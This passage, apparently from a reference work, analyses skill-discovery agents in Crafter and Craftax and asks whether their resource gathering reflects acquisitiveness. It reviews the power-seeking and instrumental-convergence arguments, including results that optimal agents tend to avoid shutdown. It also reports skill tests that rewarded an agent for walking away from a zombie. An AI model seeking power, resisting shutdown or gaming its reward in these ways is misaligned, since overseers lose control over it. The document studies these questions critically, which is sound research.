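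$$\mathcal{T}(\sigma, s) = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } c_i \text{ is the first condition that fails in } s \\ \sigma & \text{if every condition holds.} \end{cases}$$

The system applies $\mathcal{T}$ repeatedly until the answer stops changing. The agent receives only the name of the resulting skill and the state of the game, and can earn a reward only for that skill.

Suppose the target is the stone pickaxe and the agent starts with nothing, far from any tree. Condition 1 fails, which leads to MineWood. MineWood's condition, a nearby tree, also fails, which leads to FindTree. FindTree has no conditions, so the agent practises finding a tree. Once it is beside one, the same procedure stops at MineWood, and the agent cuts a piece of wood.

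Condition 1 now holds, but condition 2 fails, so the system moves to MineStone. MineStone requires a wooden pickaxe, which requires a table, which takes two pieces of wood in this program. The agent has only one, so the system returns to MineWood. After the agent gets a second piece, placing the table uses up both, and condition 1 of the original target fails again.

The agent therefore cuts another piece, makes the wooden pickaxe with it, and cuts one more before looking for stone. If the stone is near the table, the agent gathers four pieces of wood and one stone in total. If it is far away, the agent needs a second table, which raises the total to six pieces of wood. The agent can thus use MineWood, a single entry in the archive, six times to make one pickaxe.

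The order of the conditions also prevents the agent from building up much of a surplus, because it gathers only until the next condition holds and then does something else. As printed, MineWood succeeds when the agent holds at least one piece of wood, which would already be true when the agent needs a second piece for the table. Bornemann and colleagues' instructions for writing the programs avoid this problem by having them compare the amount of a resource with the amount one step earlier. Each new piece can then earn a reward, but only while MineWood is the active skill.

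### Proposing, judging and practising

In each round, a language model proposes ten skills after reading the current archive, the failed proposals and, normally, the game's source code. It translates the proposals into working programs, then acts as a judge and selects at most two. The program must be correct, the agent must have the prerequisite skills, and the skill must be new. The Craftax-Classic experiment had 25 rounds, so it could add at most 50 skills.

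The system trains a copy of the agent on each skill that the judge accepts, and adds the skill to the archive only if the copy makes progress. In Craftax-Classic, this learnability test rejected 7.1% of the skills that the judge had accepted.

Bornemann and colleagues also checked the skills that the judge admitted in Craftax-Classic. They found no exact duplicates, but 9.6% of the skills had a faulty success test, all of them skills for killing creatures. The tests counted a creature's disappearance as a kill, but the game also removes creatures that are out of sight, so an agent could earn the reward by walking away from a zombie.

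In later rounds, the language model also revises existing skills. It can change a skill's conditions but not its success test, and a revision replaces the original only if the current agent succeeds with it more often. In full Craftax, for example, the original program for killing an orc sent the agent down to the dungeon before it made a stone sword, although the materials for the sword are only available above ground. The revised program has the agent make the sword first.

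During training, the reward for a skill increases with its difficulty. If the agent currently succeeds at a skill with probability $\rho$, success earns

$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{\rho},\, 10\right),$$

so a skill with a success rate of 25% is worth 4 points, and one with a rate of 5% is worth 10. Without this adjustment, practising a difficult skill would mostly produce rewards for its easy prerequisites, such as cutting wood.

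The choice of targets also affects what the agent does with its materials. The system favours skills whose difficult conditions happen to hold already. If $P$ is the set of prerequisite skills whose conditions currently hold, the weight is roughly

$$B = \frac{1}{\prod_{k \in P} \rho_k}.$$

For example, an agent might have everything it needs for an iron pickaxe. If it gets wood and stone every time, coal half the time and iron 20% of the time, and always sets up the table and furnace successfully, the weight for the pickaxe is $1/(0.5 \times 0.2) = 10$, compared with 1 for a skill that needs only wood. An agent that obtains iron is therefore likely to receive a target that uses it. The system also excludes skills whose success test already holds, so an agent with wood doesn't receive "hold at least one piece of wood" as its next target.

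Removing this opportunistic choice of targets reduced the average score on four sets of tasks in full Craftax from 50.6 to 31.9. This kind of training teaches an agent to turn scarce materials into something else soon after getting them, rather than hoard them.

### The comparison in Craftax-Classic

Bornemann and colleagues trained CODE-SHARP for 100 million steps in each of five runs, and compared it with ELLM and OMNI on the game's 22 achievements. Both alternatives had the source code and used a much newer language model than the original systems. The last two rows below are this reference's own arithmetic, based on the published success rates, and readers should recheck them:

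| | CODE-SHARP | ELLM | OMNI | Achievement list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success over 22 achievements | 67.2% | 39.8% | 39.2% | – |
| Mean success over the seven "Collect" achievements | 80% | 43% | 33% | – |
| Collection share of summed success | 38% | 34% | 27% | 32% |

The three collection shares fall on both sides of the achievement list's 32%. If language models generally steered agents towards collecting, we would expect OMNI's share to be above 32% too. ELLM and OMNI have almost the same overall success, so the seven-point difference between their collection shares can't come from one agent being more capable.

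CODE-SHARP's collection share of 38% is about seven points higher than we would expect from an agent of similar ability trained on the game's reward. The PPO agent of Naderi and colleagues, which trained on that reward, had collection shares of 30% and 31% when it was unlocking 12 and 17 achievements per episode. CODE-SHARP's success rates add up to 14.8, which is between those two stages. Drinking doesn't explain the excess. Leaving it out lowers the achievement list's share to 29% but can't lower CODE-SHARP's below 33%, whatever its success rate for drinking.

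However, CODE-SHARP was even better at making tools, with a mean success rate of about 98% across the six "Make" achievements. These are 27% of the achievements on the list but account for about 40% of its summed success rates, so making is more overrepresented than collecting.

The other nine achievements, which involve placing, fighting, eating and waking, average only about 37%. An agent must place a table and a furnace to make iron tools, so those two achievements should also be close to 98%. If they are, the remaining seven average about 19%.

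A similar split probably exists within collecting. Tools require wood, stone, coal and iron, so the agent must get each of these almost every time. The average over all seven kinds of collecting is 80%, so its success with saplings, diamonds and drinking can average only a little over half. CODE-SHARP was therefore very good at everything needed for iron tools, including the gathering, and much worse at most of the rest. A general tendency to collect materials should have helped with saplings too.

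The medians suggest the same all-or-nothing pattern. In a separate test with a smaller language model, CODE-SHARP's mean was 73.3% and its median 96.3%, so it could do most achievements almost perfectly and some hardly at all. ELLM's median was 8.1% and OMNI's 15.8%, far below their means of about 40%. With so many achievements close to zero or 100%, failing to find a single skill can change the collection share by several points.

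These success rates also differ from those in the earlier sections because they measure what an agent can do when instructed, whereas Hafner's reward-free agents received no instructions. A high rate for Collect Wood in CODE-SHARP means that the agent reliably gets wood when its target requires it. CODE-SHARP's agent always has a target, so the rate doesn't measure whether it would get wood without one.

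In a follow-up experiment, Bornemann and colleagues trained the same agents for another 200 million steps after the first 100 million, with only diamond mining and its prerequisite skills as targets. The agents then obtained a diamond in 63.2% of attempts. Their programs were the same as before, and the extra collecting came from people choosing diamonds as the goal.

### Categories, source code and Minecraft recipes

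It is hard to tell from these experiments even what the language model would propose on its own. The system assigns each proposal a random category from a list the researchers wrote, and the published prompt requires the proposal to fit it. The prompt shows only a placeholder for the category, but the labels on the finished skills suggest five: navigation, resource gathering, crafting, fighting and survival. If those are the categories and each is equally likely, about a fifth of all proposals must be for gathering, whatever the language model would otherwise propose.

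When several proposals are valid, the published instructions also tell the judge to favour those from categories with few skills so far. Both rules make the archive more varied, which is sensible if the aim is a capable agent, but they make the number of skills in each category a poor measure of which kinds of skill the models would favour without them.

For the longer runs in full Craftax, Bornemann and colleagues removed all references to rewards and achievements from the source code, but they provided a tutorial by the game's developers, which presumably explains how to make progress. They started the archive with three skills of their own (finding a tree, a lake and a cow). Finding a tree leads directly to collecting wood, and finding a lake leads directly to drinking.

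CODE-SHARP's results without the source code give a better idea of what the language model contributes. Its mean success in Craftax-Classic fell from 73.3% to 62.3%, but its median stayed at about 97%, so the loss came from achievements it never managed rather than a slight decline across all of them. It had no working skills for making iron tools or mining diamonds because the language model relied on Minecraft's recipes, which differ from Craftax's.

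This is the same kind of mistake that Park and colleagues' language model made about Crafter's tables. Cutting a tree yields wood in both games, so knowledge of Minecraft is often correct about collecting in Crafter but wrong about recipes. Setting both iron tools and the diamond to zero in the main comparison's results would raise the collection share from 38% to between 39% and 44%, depending on how often the agent had found diamonds. An agent can therefore appear more inclined to collect simply because its language model gets the recipes wrong.

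A cleaner test would drop the categories and use a game with unfamiliar materials and recipes. Researchers could then count the proposals before the judge and the learnability test remove any.

### Counting the skills in one archive

The longer runs had 100 rounds and two billion training steps each, and ended with about 90 skills on average. Bornemann and colleagues set a minimum for the agent's health so that hunger and tiredness couldn't end an episode early. They published the complete archive from one of the three runs, with the type and prerequisites of every skill. It has 96 entries, of which three are the starting skills. The counts below are again this reference's own and should be rechecked. The last column shows how many of the 93 discovered skills need at least one skill of that type somewhere in their chain of prerequisites:

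| Type, as labelled | Discovered skills | Share of the 93 | Discovered skills that depend on this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 45 | 48% | 91 |
| Gathering | 12 | 13% | 61 |
| Crafting | 12 | 13% | 60 |
| Fighting | 12 | 13% | 40 |
| Survival | 12 | 13% | 24 |

Gathering makes up 13% of the discovered skills, the same as the share of "Collect" achievements in full Craftax. By this count, collecting is not overrepresented in the archive. The share is also lower than the 20% we would expect if five categories were equally likely and skills from each passed selection at the same rate.

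Some of the archive's labels need correcting. It labels FindIron as gathering, although the skill succeeds when the agent is near iron, and it labels the very similar FindCoal as navigation. Two other gathering skills open chests to get a bow or arrows, which aren't raw materials. Nine skills (10%) meet the definition of a collection skill used here. Adding the four drinking skills, which the archive labels as survival, raises the share to 14%.

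The nine skills gather only five materials, because three gather coal, two gather stone and two gather saplings. One sapling skill starts near a cow and the other near grass, but both end with the agent holding a sapling. Bornemann and colleagues acknowledge that their check for exact duplicates doesn't detect near-duplicates like these.

This kind of splitting inflates the share of navigation skills even more. Seven skills concern the ladder that leads down from the Gnomish Mines, the game's third level. Three are for checking whether the ladder is in view, and the other four are for approaching it, facing it, stepping onto it and climbing down. A person might call all seven "take the ladder", and merging them would raise the share of every other type.

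The published prompt prevents gathering skills from multiplying in the same way by instructing the language model not to count a skill for mining two pieces of wood as new if one for mining wood already exists. This rule excludes skills that differ only in quantity, which include most stockpiling skills. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, by contrast, lists nine separate goals for each material. The number of collection skills in a system can therefore depend on a single instruction about what counts as new.

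The share of collecting skills also depends on how long discovery runs. If the archive lists skills in order of discovery, as it appears to, five of the first 19 (26%) add material to the inventory, but only four of the remaining 74 (5%) do. Once the archive contained skills for wood, stone, coal, saplings and iron, most new skills were for exploring, fighting and surviving on deeper levels.

### Gathering inside other skills

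Few skills in the archive are for gathering, but many depend on it. Of the 93 discovered skills, 61 (66%) have a gathering skill somewhere in their chain of prerequisites, and all 61 chains include MineWood. An agent working through these skills would therefore cut a lot of wood, even though only one skill in the archive is for cutting wood.

The stone pickaxe shows how the two counts differ. Bornemann and colleagues measure a skill's complexity as one plus the complexities of all its direct prerequisites:

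$$C(\sigma) = 1 + \sum_i C(u_i).$$

Finding a tree has a complexity of 1. Mining wood requires finding a tree, so its complexity is $1 + 1 = 2$, and placing a table requires wood, so its complexity is $1 + 2 = 3$. A wooden pickaxe requires both wood and a table, which gives $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$. Mining stone requires the wooden pickaxe and a skill for finding stone, which gives $1 + 6 + 1 = 8$. A stone pickaxe requires wood, stone and a table, which gives $1 + 2 + 8 + 3 = 14$.

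The total of 14 counts a skill every time it appears. MineWood appears four times and MineStone once, so gathering makes up five of the 14, or 36%. If each skill is counted once, two of the seven (29%) are for gathering. Neither figure measures the share of time the agent spends gathering, which depends on how far it has to walk and how long each action takes.

Sixty skills depend on crafting, so a high count of dependent skills doesn't set gathering apart from it. The two nearly always occur together, because the agent cuts wood in these programs mainly to make tables, tools and torches. Navigation is more common than either, since the agent has to find almost everything before it can use it. Frequent use as a prerequisite is therefore not evidence of a drive, because by that measure the agent's strongest drive would be to look for things.

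Some skills also depend on wood only indirectly. Only 13 skills depend directly on a gathering skill, namely the 12 crafting skills and one for killing a mage with a bow. The others depend on gathering only through tools. For instance, the skill for turning to face the ladder up from the Gnomish Mines counts as depending on wood because the agent must kill eight creatures on the level above before it can reach the mines, and the program for killing them requires a wooden sword.

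The game requires the eight kills, but the language model added the sword condition when it wrote the program. Removing that one condition would reduce the number of skills that depend on gathering from 61 to 50. A skill graph therefore reflects its author's ideas about sensible preparation as well as the rules of the game.

The programs require few materials. The largest requirement in the archive is three pieces of iron and three of coal for iron armour, the same amounts as in the recipe. Bornemann and colleagues do encourage larger reserves in one of their instructions for revising skills, which is to adjust numerical thresholds so that the agent gathers enough at the start and doesn't have to go back for more. Such a revision is kept only if it raises the success rate, so any extra stock has to help the agent complete the skill.

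Larger reserves also appear when a language model combines the finished skills into plans. In the full Craftax tests, Bornemann and colleagues gave a planner a series of tasks and the archive of skills. They report that the planner routinely added steps that the tasks didn't require but that might help, such as making additional tools or "stockpiling resources". In their published prompt, they encourage some preparation, especially making essential tools, but warn that too many extra steps could distract the agent. The agent was therefore following the planner's instructions for an assigned task when it stockpiled.

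## Whether collecting without a task amounts to acquisitiveness

A planner may stockpile materials because its instructions call for spares. An agent that trains without a task has no such instructions, so any surplus it builds up needs another explanation. An argument from AI safety researchers may provide one: agents with very different goals would all seek resources because resources help with most goals. The researchers developed this argument for systems far more capable than anything that plays Crafter, but in a small game both the goals and the resources can be counted.

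### Why resources might serve almost any goal

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have several "drives", including one to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the underlying idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues an instrumental goal as a means to something else, and a final goal for its own sake. The thesis is that some instrumental goals make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom included acquiring resources among these goals because an agent with advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, such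 as computers for better planning or defences for what it already had.

Even a modest final goal could lead to unlimited acquisition. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check and recheck that there really are 32. Each check is less useful than the last, but the agent continues as long as using the resources has no downside and it has no better use for them.

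These conditions don't hold in Crafter. Bostrom accepts that acquisition may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to gather resources or to turn them into something useful. A Crafter agent must spend time collecting each piece of wood, can hold only nine pieces, and can use them for only seven of its 17 actions.

Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to file them. Similarly, an agent that cuts two pieces of wood because it needs two has an instrumental reason to gather, but it isn't acquisitive in the sense used here, because it keeps no more than it uses. The paperclip agent is acquisitive in this sense, even though it doesn't value resources for their own sake. Gathering is therefore evidence that materials are useful, but it is evidence of acquisitiveness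 only if the agent keeps a surplus.

### Agents without an assigned task

A "reward-free" agent has no assigned task, but it still maximises an intrinsic reward, such as RND's novelty bonus, which collecting wood could serve. Its collecting is therefore weaker evidence of acquisitiveness than it may seem. Even Hafner's random agent, which had no reward of any kind, cut wood in about a quarter of its episodes.

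An intrinsic reward can give an agent instrumental reasons, just as a task reward can. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) notes that in Atari games, staying alive helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as complete the game. Hafner's reward-free agents, however, could keep earning intrinsic reward after dying. This design choice largely removed their reason for self-preservation, the first convergent goal that Bostrom discusses.

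Skills for collecting would be the best evidence for convergence if objectives with little else in common all led to gathering. Suppose 22 agents each have a different Crafter achievement as their only goal. Five could in principle succeed without holding a material, because their goals are drinking, eating a cow, waking up, and defeating a zombie or a skeleton. The other 17 (77%) would have to gather something, and 14 (64%) would have to cut wood. An agent whose goal is unknown would therefore probably need wood, which is a small version of what the thesis claims about resources in general.

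However, Hafner chose those 22 goals, and most of them are steps in a crafting system. The intrinsic objectives are less closely tied to crafting, so it would be stronger evidence if they all led to gathering. But they aren't a random sample of possible objectives either. Objectives based on novelty, uncertainty and distinguishability all reward an agent for changing something about its situation. An agent rewarded for familiar, predictable surroundings might stand still. Bostrom's thesis also covers a wide range of situations, so results from one type of game can support only a small part of it.

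### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues formalized part of the argument. They consider a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows the current state and its reward depends only on that state. They keep the world fixed and work out which actions are optimal for most reward functions. To define "most", they take a reward function and list every way of reassigning its values among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every such list, it is better at least as often as it is worse.

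For example, suppose an agent stands beside a tree and must eventually settle into one state forever. It can walk away and end up with nothing, or cut wood and end up with the wood, a table or a pickaxe. Only the final state matters, and the four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 in one of 24 possible orders. Walking away is optimal in the six orders where "nothing" has the highest reward, and cutting wood is optimal in the other 18. Cutting wood is optimal more often because it leads to more of the end states, so the agent doesn't need a preference for wood to cut it.

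Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ end states is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 and only the long run matters, the agent's power is therefore 3/4 after cutting the wood and 1/2 after walking away.

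The theorems apply only if the states reachable through one action include a matching copy of those reachable through the other, and the two groups are suitably separate, so a larger number of options is not enough. The most widely applicable theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward. It implies that such an agent tends to avoid any single final state, including being shut down, if it can reach others instead.

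The separation condition is a problem for the wood example, because a real Crafter agent that walks past one tree can usually cut another. Turner and colleagues also prove that two states have almost the same power if the agent can reliably move between them in one step in either direction. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most $1-\gamma$. Suppose an agent with a pickaxe places a stone on the path in front of it. It could mine the stone again on the next step, so if we ignore hunger and the time of day, it has nearly the same power with or without the stone. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap is at most 0.01. Under these theorems, a far-sighted agent therefore has much more reason to keep materials within reach and stay alive than to fill its inventory.

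Having more power isn't always optimal either. In another example by Turner and colleagues, one route keeps three end states available, while another leads more directly to two of those three. The first route gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. In Crafter, gathering extra wood could be a similar detour.

None of Turner and colleagues' theorems is specifically about accumulating resources. They conjecture a link to resource accumulation by extrapolating from their results. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of these arguments, points out that they suggest this link "without extended argument".

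### Trained agents

Crafter agents are far from optimal and see only part of the world, so the theorems don't apply to them directly. A novelty bonus also fades with experience, so it isn't a fixed reward for each state.

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues adapt their definition of power to agents that don't know everything they could do. Suppose a world has five end states, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that acts randomly has a power of 1/2. If it learns to reach three of the states and choose the best, its power rises to 3/4, and with all five it rises to 5/6. A route that offers a well-informed agent more options than another route may therefore offer fewer to a beginner.

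By this measure, wood would have given Hafner's reward-free agents little power, since they usually didn't make a table with it and hardly ever mined stone. If they had built up large stocks of wood, its usefulness for advanced crafting would have been a poor explanation for them.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that similar tendencies don't require optimal behaviour. Their result applies when changing the decision-maker's settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. They also found the tendency in a decision-maker that ignores rewards, picks a possible outcome at random and then brings it about.

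An agent in Crafter can hold zero to nine pieces of wood and zero to nine saplings, which makes 100 combinations. If it picked a combination at random as its goal and could reach any of them, it would gather something 99% of the time and aim for an average of 4.5 pieces of wood. It would look like a gatherer, although it had no preference for holding more. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish choosing a random goal from choosing random actions, just as driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random.

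Turner and Tadepalli also analyse an inventory-based reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where each item displayed at the end is worth a fixed amount. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the value of an item outside can't lead it there. If an algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword, but the trained agent stays in the first room with a key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their values would then send the agent out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are generally easier to redirect in this way, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

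Hafner's reward-free agents were probably closer to DQN in this respect. They reached stone so rarely that a higher reward for it might have had little effect at first.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers the goals an agent might learn during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that reaches it could have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level. Only a level with the coin somewhere else would show which. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects at random among all goals that fit the agent's behaviour. They then consider a new situation where the agent can shut down or continue. If it can reach $n$ suitable states that it can return to indefinitely, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least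 90% for nine such states.

Krakovna and Kramar's result requires rewards that are never negative, a high discount rate, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. They list these as simplifying assumptions that future work should relax. The result is also about shutdown and doesn't show that the agent would gather anything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) claims more broadly that training highly capable agents would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. Novelty rewards can reinforce wood-cutting in Crafter, but this doesn't show whether the agent has learned a goal of having wood or just a habit of cutting trees.

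Philosophers have questioned whether the argument supports predictions even about very capable agents. Gallow found in *Instrumental Divergence* that randomly selected desires do favour some choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's desires. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that Gallow doesn't count power-seeking among the convergent goals. But the bias against chance might lead an agent to keep a reserve of wood in case it can't find a tree later.

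Tarsney partly defends the argument. He notes that the existing theorems make fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals and choices, and proposes a more general version in which power is a convergent goal. However, he proves that this version can't always rank two options by power. In Crafter, an agent might have to choose between making a pickaxe and a sword with its last piece of wood. The pickaxe is better for mining and the sword for fighting, so we can't say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants to do. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and a Crafter agent with nine pieces of wood is in a very different situation.

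### Other reasons to gather

Agents in crafting games also gather for reasons that don't require acquisitiveness:

| Explanation | What we would expect | What acquisitiveness would add |
|---|---|---|
| The tech tree requires materials | Gathering in proportion to recipes, and less of it when tools are available without crafting | Gathering beyond what recipes need, even where crafting has no purpose |
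| The inventory is easy to see | As much interest in tools as in materials, and in spending as in gaining | A specific interest in gaining and keeping things |
| People chose the categories | Changes in the collection share when the labels change but behaviour doesn't | Larger holdings whatever the labels |
| Materials are new to the agent | Interest that fades with experience | Gathering that continues after the novelty has gone |

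The tech tree is the best-supported explanation. In Hafner's data and in Naderi and colleagues' data, collection shares were generally lower for agents that got further. This trend doesn't fit well with Turner and Tadepalli's speculation, which would suggest that acquisitiveness grows with an agent's ability. But it doesn't refute their speculation, because a pickaxe is also a source of power and collection shares don't count pickaxes.

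The argument from the inventory display is more indirect. Naderi and colleagues count 18 possible textures for the map and 16 for the agent's inventory and health, so nearly half of the textures show the agent's own state. An objective that rewards visible changes could therefore lead an agent to gather materials without giving it any reason to keep them.

*Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) shows how much a count can depend on the categories. It tested several methods that store skills as program functions. One of them, Voyager, added a new function after each Crafter episode without merging any, and ended up with 483 near-duplicates. The paper also reports 212 almost identical functions for collecting one wood log. If these are among the 483, they make up 44% of the library. Merging them into one would then leave 272 functions and reduce the share for collecting a log to 0.4%, without changing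 what the agent can do.

These explanations can all be true at once, and they don't rule out acquisitiveness. But they mean we would expect a high collection share even from an agent that isn't acquisitive.

### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

A brief search found no studies in Crafter, Craftax or Minecraft that measured hoarding or hid the inventory display to separate these explanations, though some may exist. The designs below are therefore proposals.

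Researchers could test whether the inventory display drives gathering by calculating RND's bonus from the map alone, while still letting the policy see the whole image, including the inventory. A new icon or number would then earn no bonus. If the display is the main reason for gathering, the agent should cut wood much less often. The effect should be smaller if the tech tree is the main reason, because tables and tools still lead to new things on the map.

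Researchers could also add an equally visible counter unrelated to possessions, such as one that rises when the agent steps on sand. If the agent raises this counter as readily as it gathers wood, the display probably matters more than the materials.

Another version of the game could make gathering unnecessary by giving the agent every tool at the start and making crafting useless, while leaving all the materials in the world. An agent that gathers only to advance through the tech tree would then have no reason to cut wood. Mining stone would be a worse test, since it also clears a path through rock.

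Hiding the inventory display, as in the first experiment, would make the result more informative. Otherwise, an agent might keep gathering just because the inventory numbers change. If it gathered useless materials even when the display didn't affect its reward, neither the display nor the tech tree could easily explain the gathering.

**Make carrying costly.** The convergence argument predicts that an agent will keep a reserve when it is cheap and worth having, so a suitable test would charge different prices for carrying materials. Suppose an agent uses one piece of wood every 50 steps, starting as soon as it returns from the trees, and each round trip takes 40 steps. If carrying one piece for one step costs as much as $h$ steps of time, and the agent brings back $n$ pieces per trip, the cost per piece is

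$$\frac{40}{n} + 25h(n-1).$$

The best number of pieces of wood to carry is nine if there is no carrying penalty, four if $h = 0.1$, and one if $h = 1$. An agent that gathers only for later use should therefore carry less as the penalty rises. If a well-trained agent consistently carried much more than the best amount, it might value holding wood for its own sake, or have a habit that training hadn't corrected.

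A reward can also be designed to limit how much an agent gathers. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a simulated agent with target levels of 1 and 2 for two resources. Its levels stayed close to these targets however long the simulation lasted. The experiment didn't use a crafting game, and the agent consumed its resources rather than storing them, so its behavior is closer to drinking in Crafter than to collecting wood. But the experiment shows that an agent can learn to seek resources without accumulating them.

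**Count what the agent never uses.** For each material, researchers could compare the number of items the agent holds at step $t$ with the number it uses before the episode ends:

$$\text{surplus}_t = \max(0,\; I_t - U_{t:T}).$$

Here $I_t$ is the number held at step $t$, and $U_{t:T}$ is the number used between step $t$ and the final step $T$. If an agent holds nine pieces of wood and later uses four, its surplus is five. This would be the easiest of these experiments to run because it needs only a record of the inventory and the agent's actions.

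A surplus would not by itself show acquisitiveness. An agent that dies early may leave behind wood it would have used, so the best comparison is between episodes of similar length. Crafter also has no general way to discard things. According to Hafner's table of actions, an agent can use coal and iron only for iron tools, and no action uses diamonds. Every diamond would therefore count as surplus, even if the agent would have dropped it given the option. Adding a "Drop" action, and perhaps a reason to use it, would make surplus a much better measure of acquisitiveness.

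Researchers could test whether an agent gathers because of the novelty bonus by training it until the bonus for picking up wood is about the same as the bonus for ordinary walking. If novelty was the reason, the agent should then gather less, much as Burda and colleagues' agents handled objects less once doing so became repetitive.

A policy may take time to lose any habit, so continued gathering after the reward faded wouldn't prove that the agent was acquisitive. Gathering could be compared with another behaviour that had been equally rewarding and become equally familiar, such as placing tables. If table-placing faded but the agent kept filling its inventory with wood it never used, that would be much better evidence of a tendency to acquire. The test would work best with rewards like RND's, because C-TeC's reward doesn't fade to zero in the same way.
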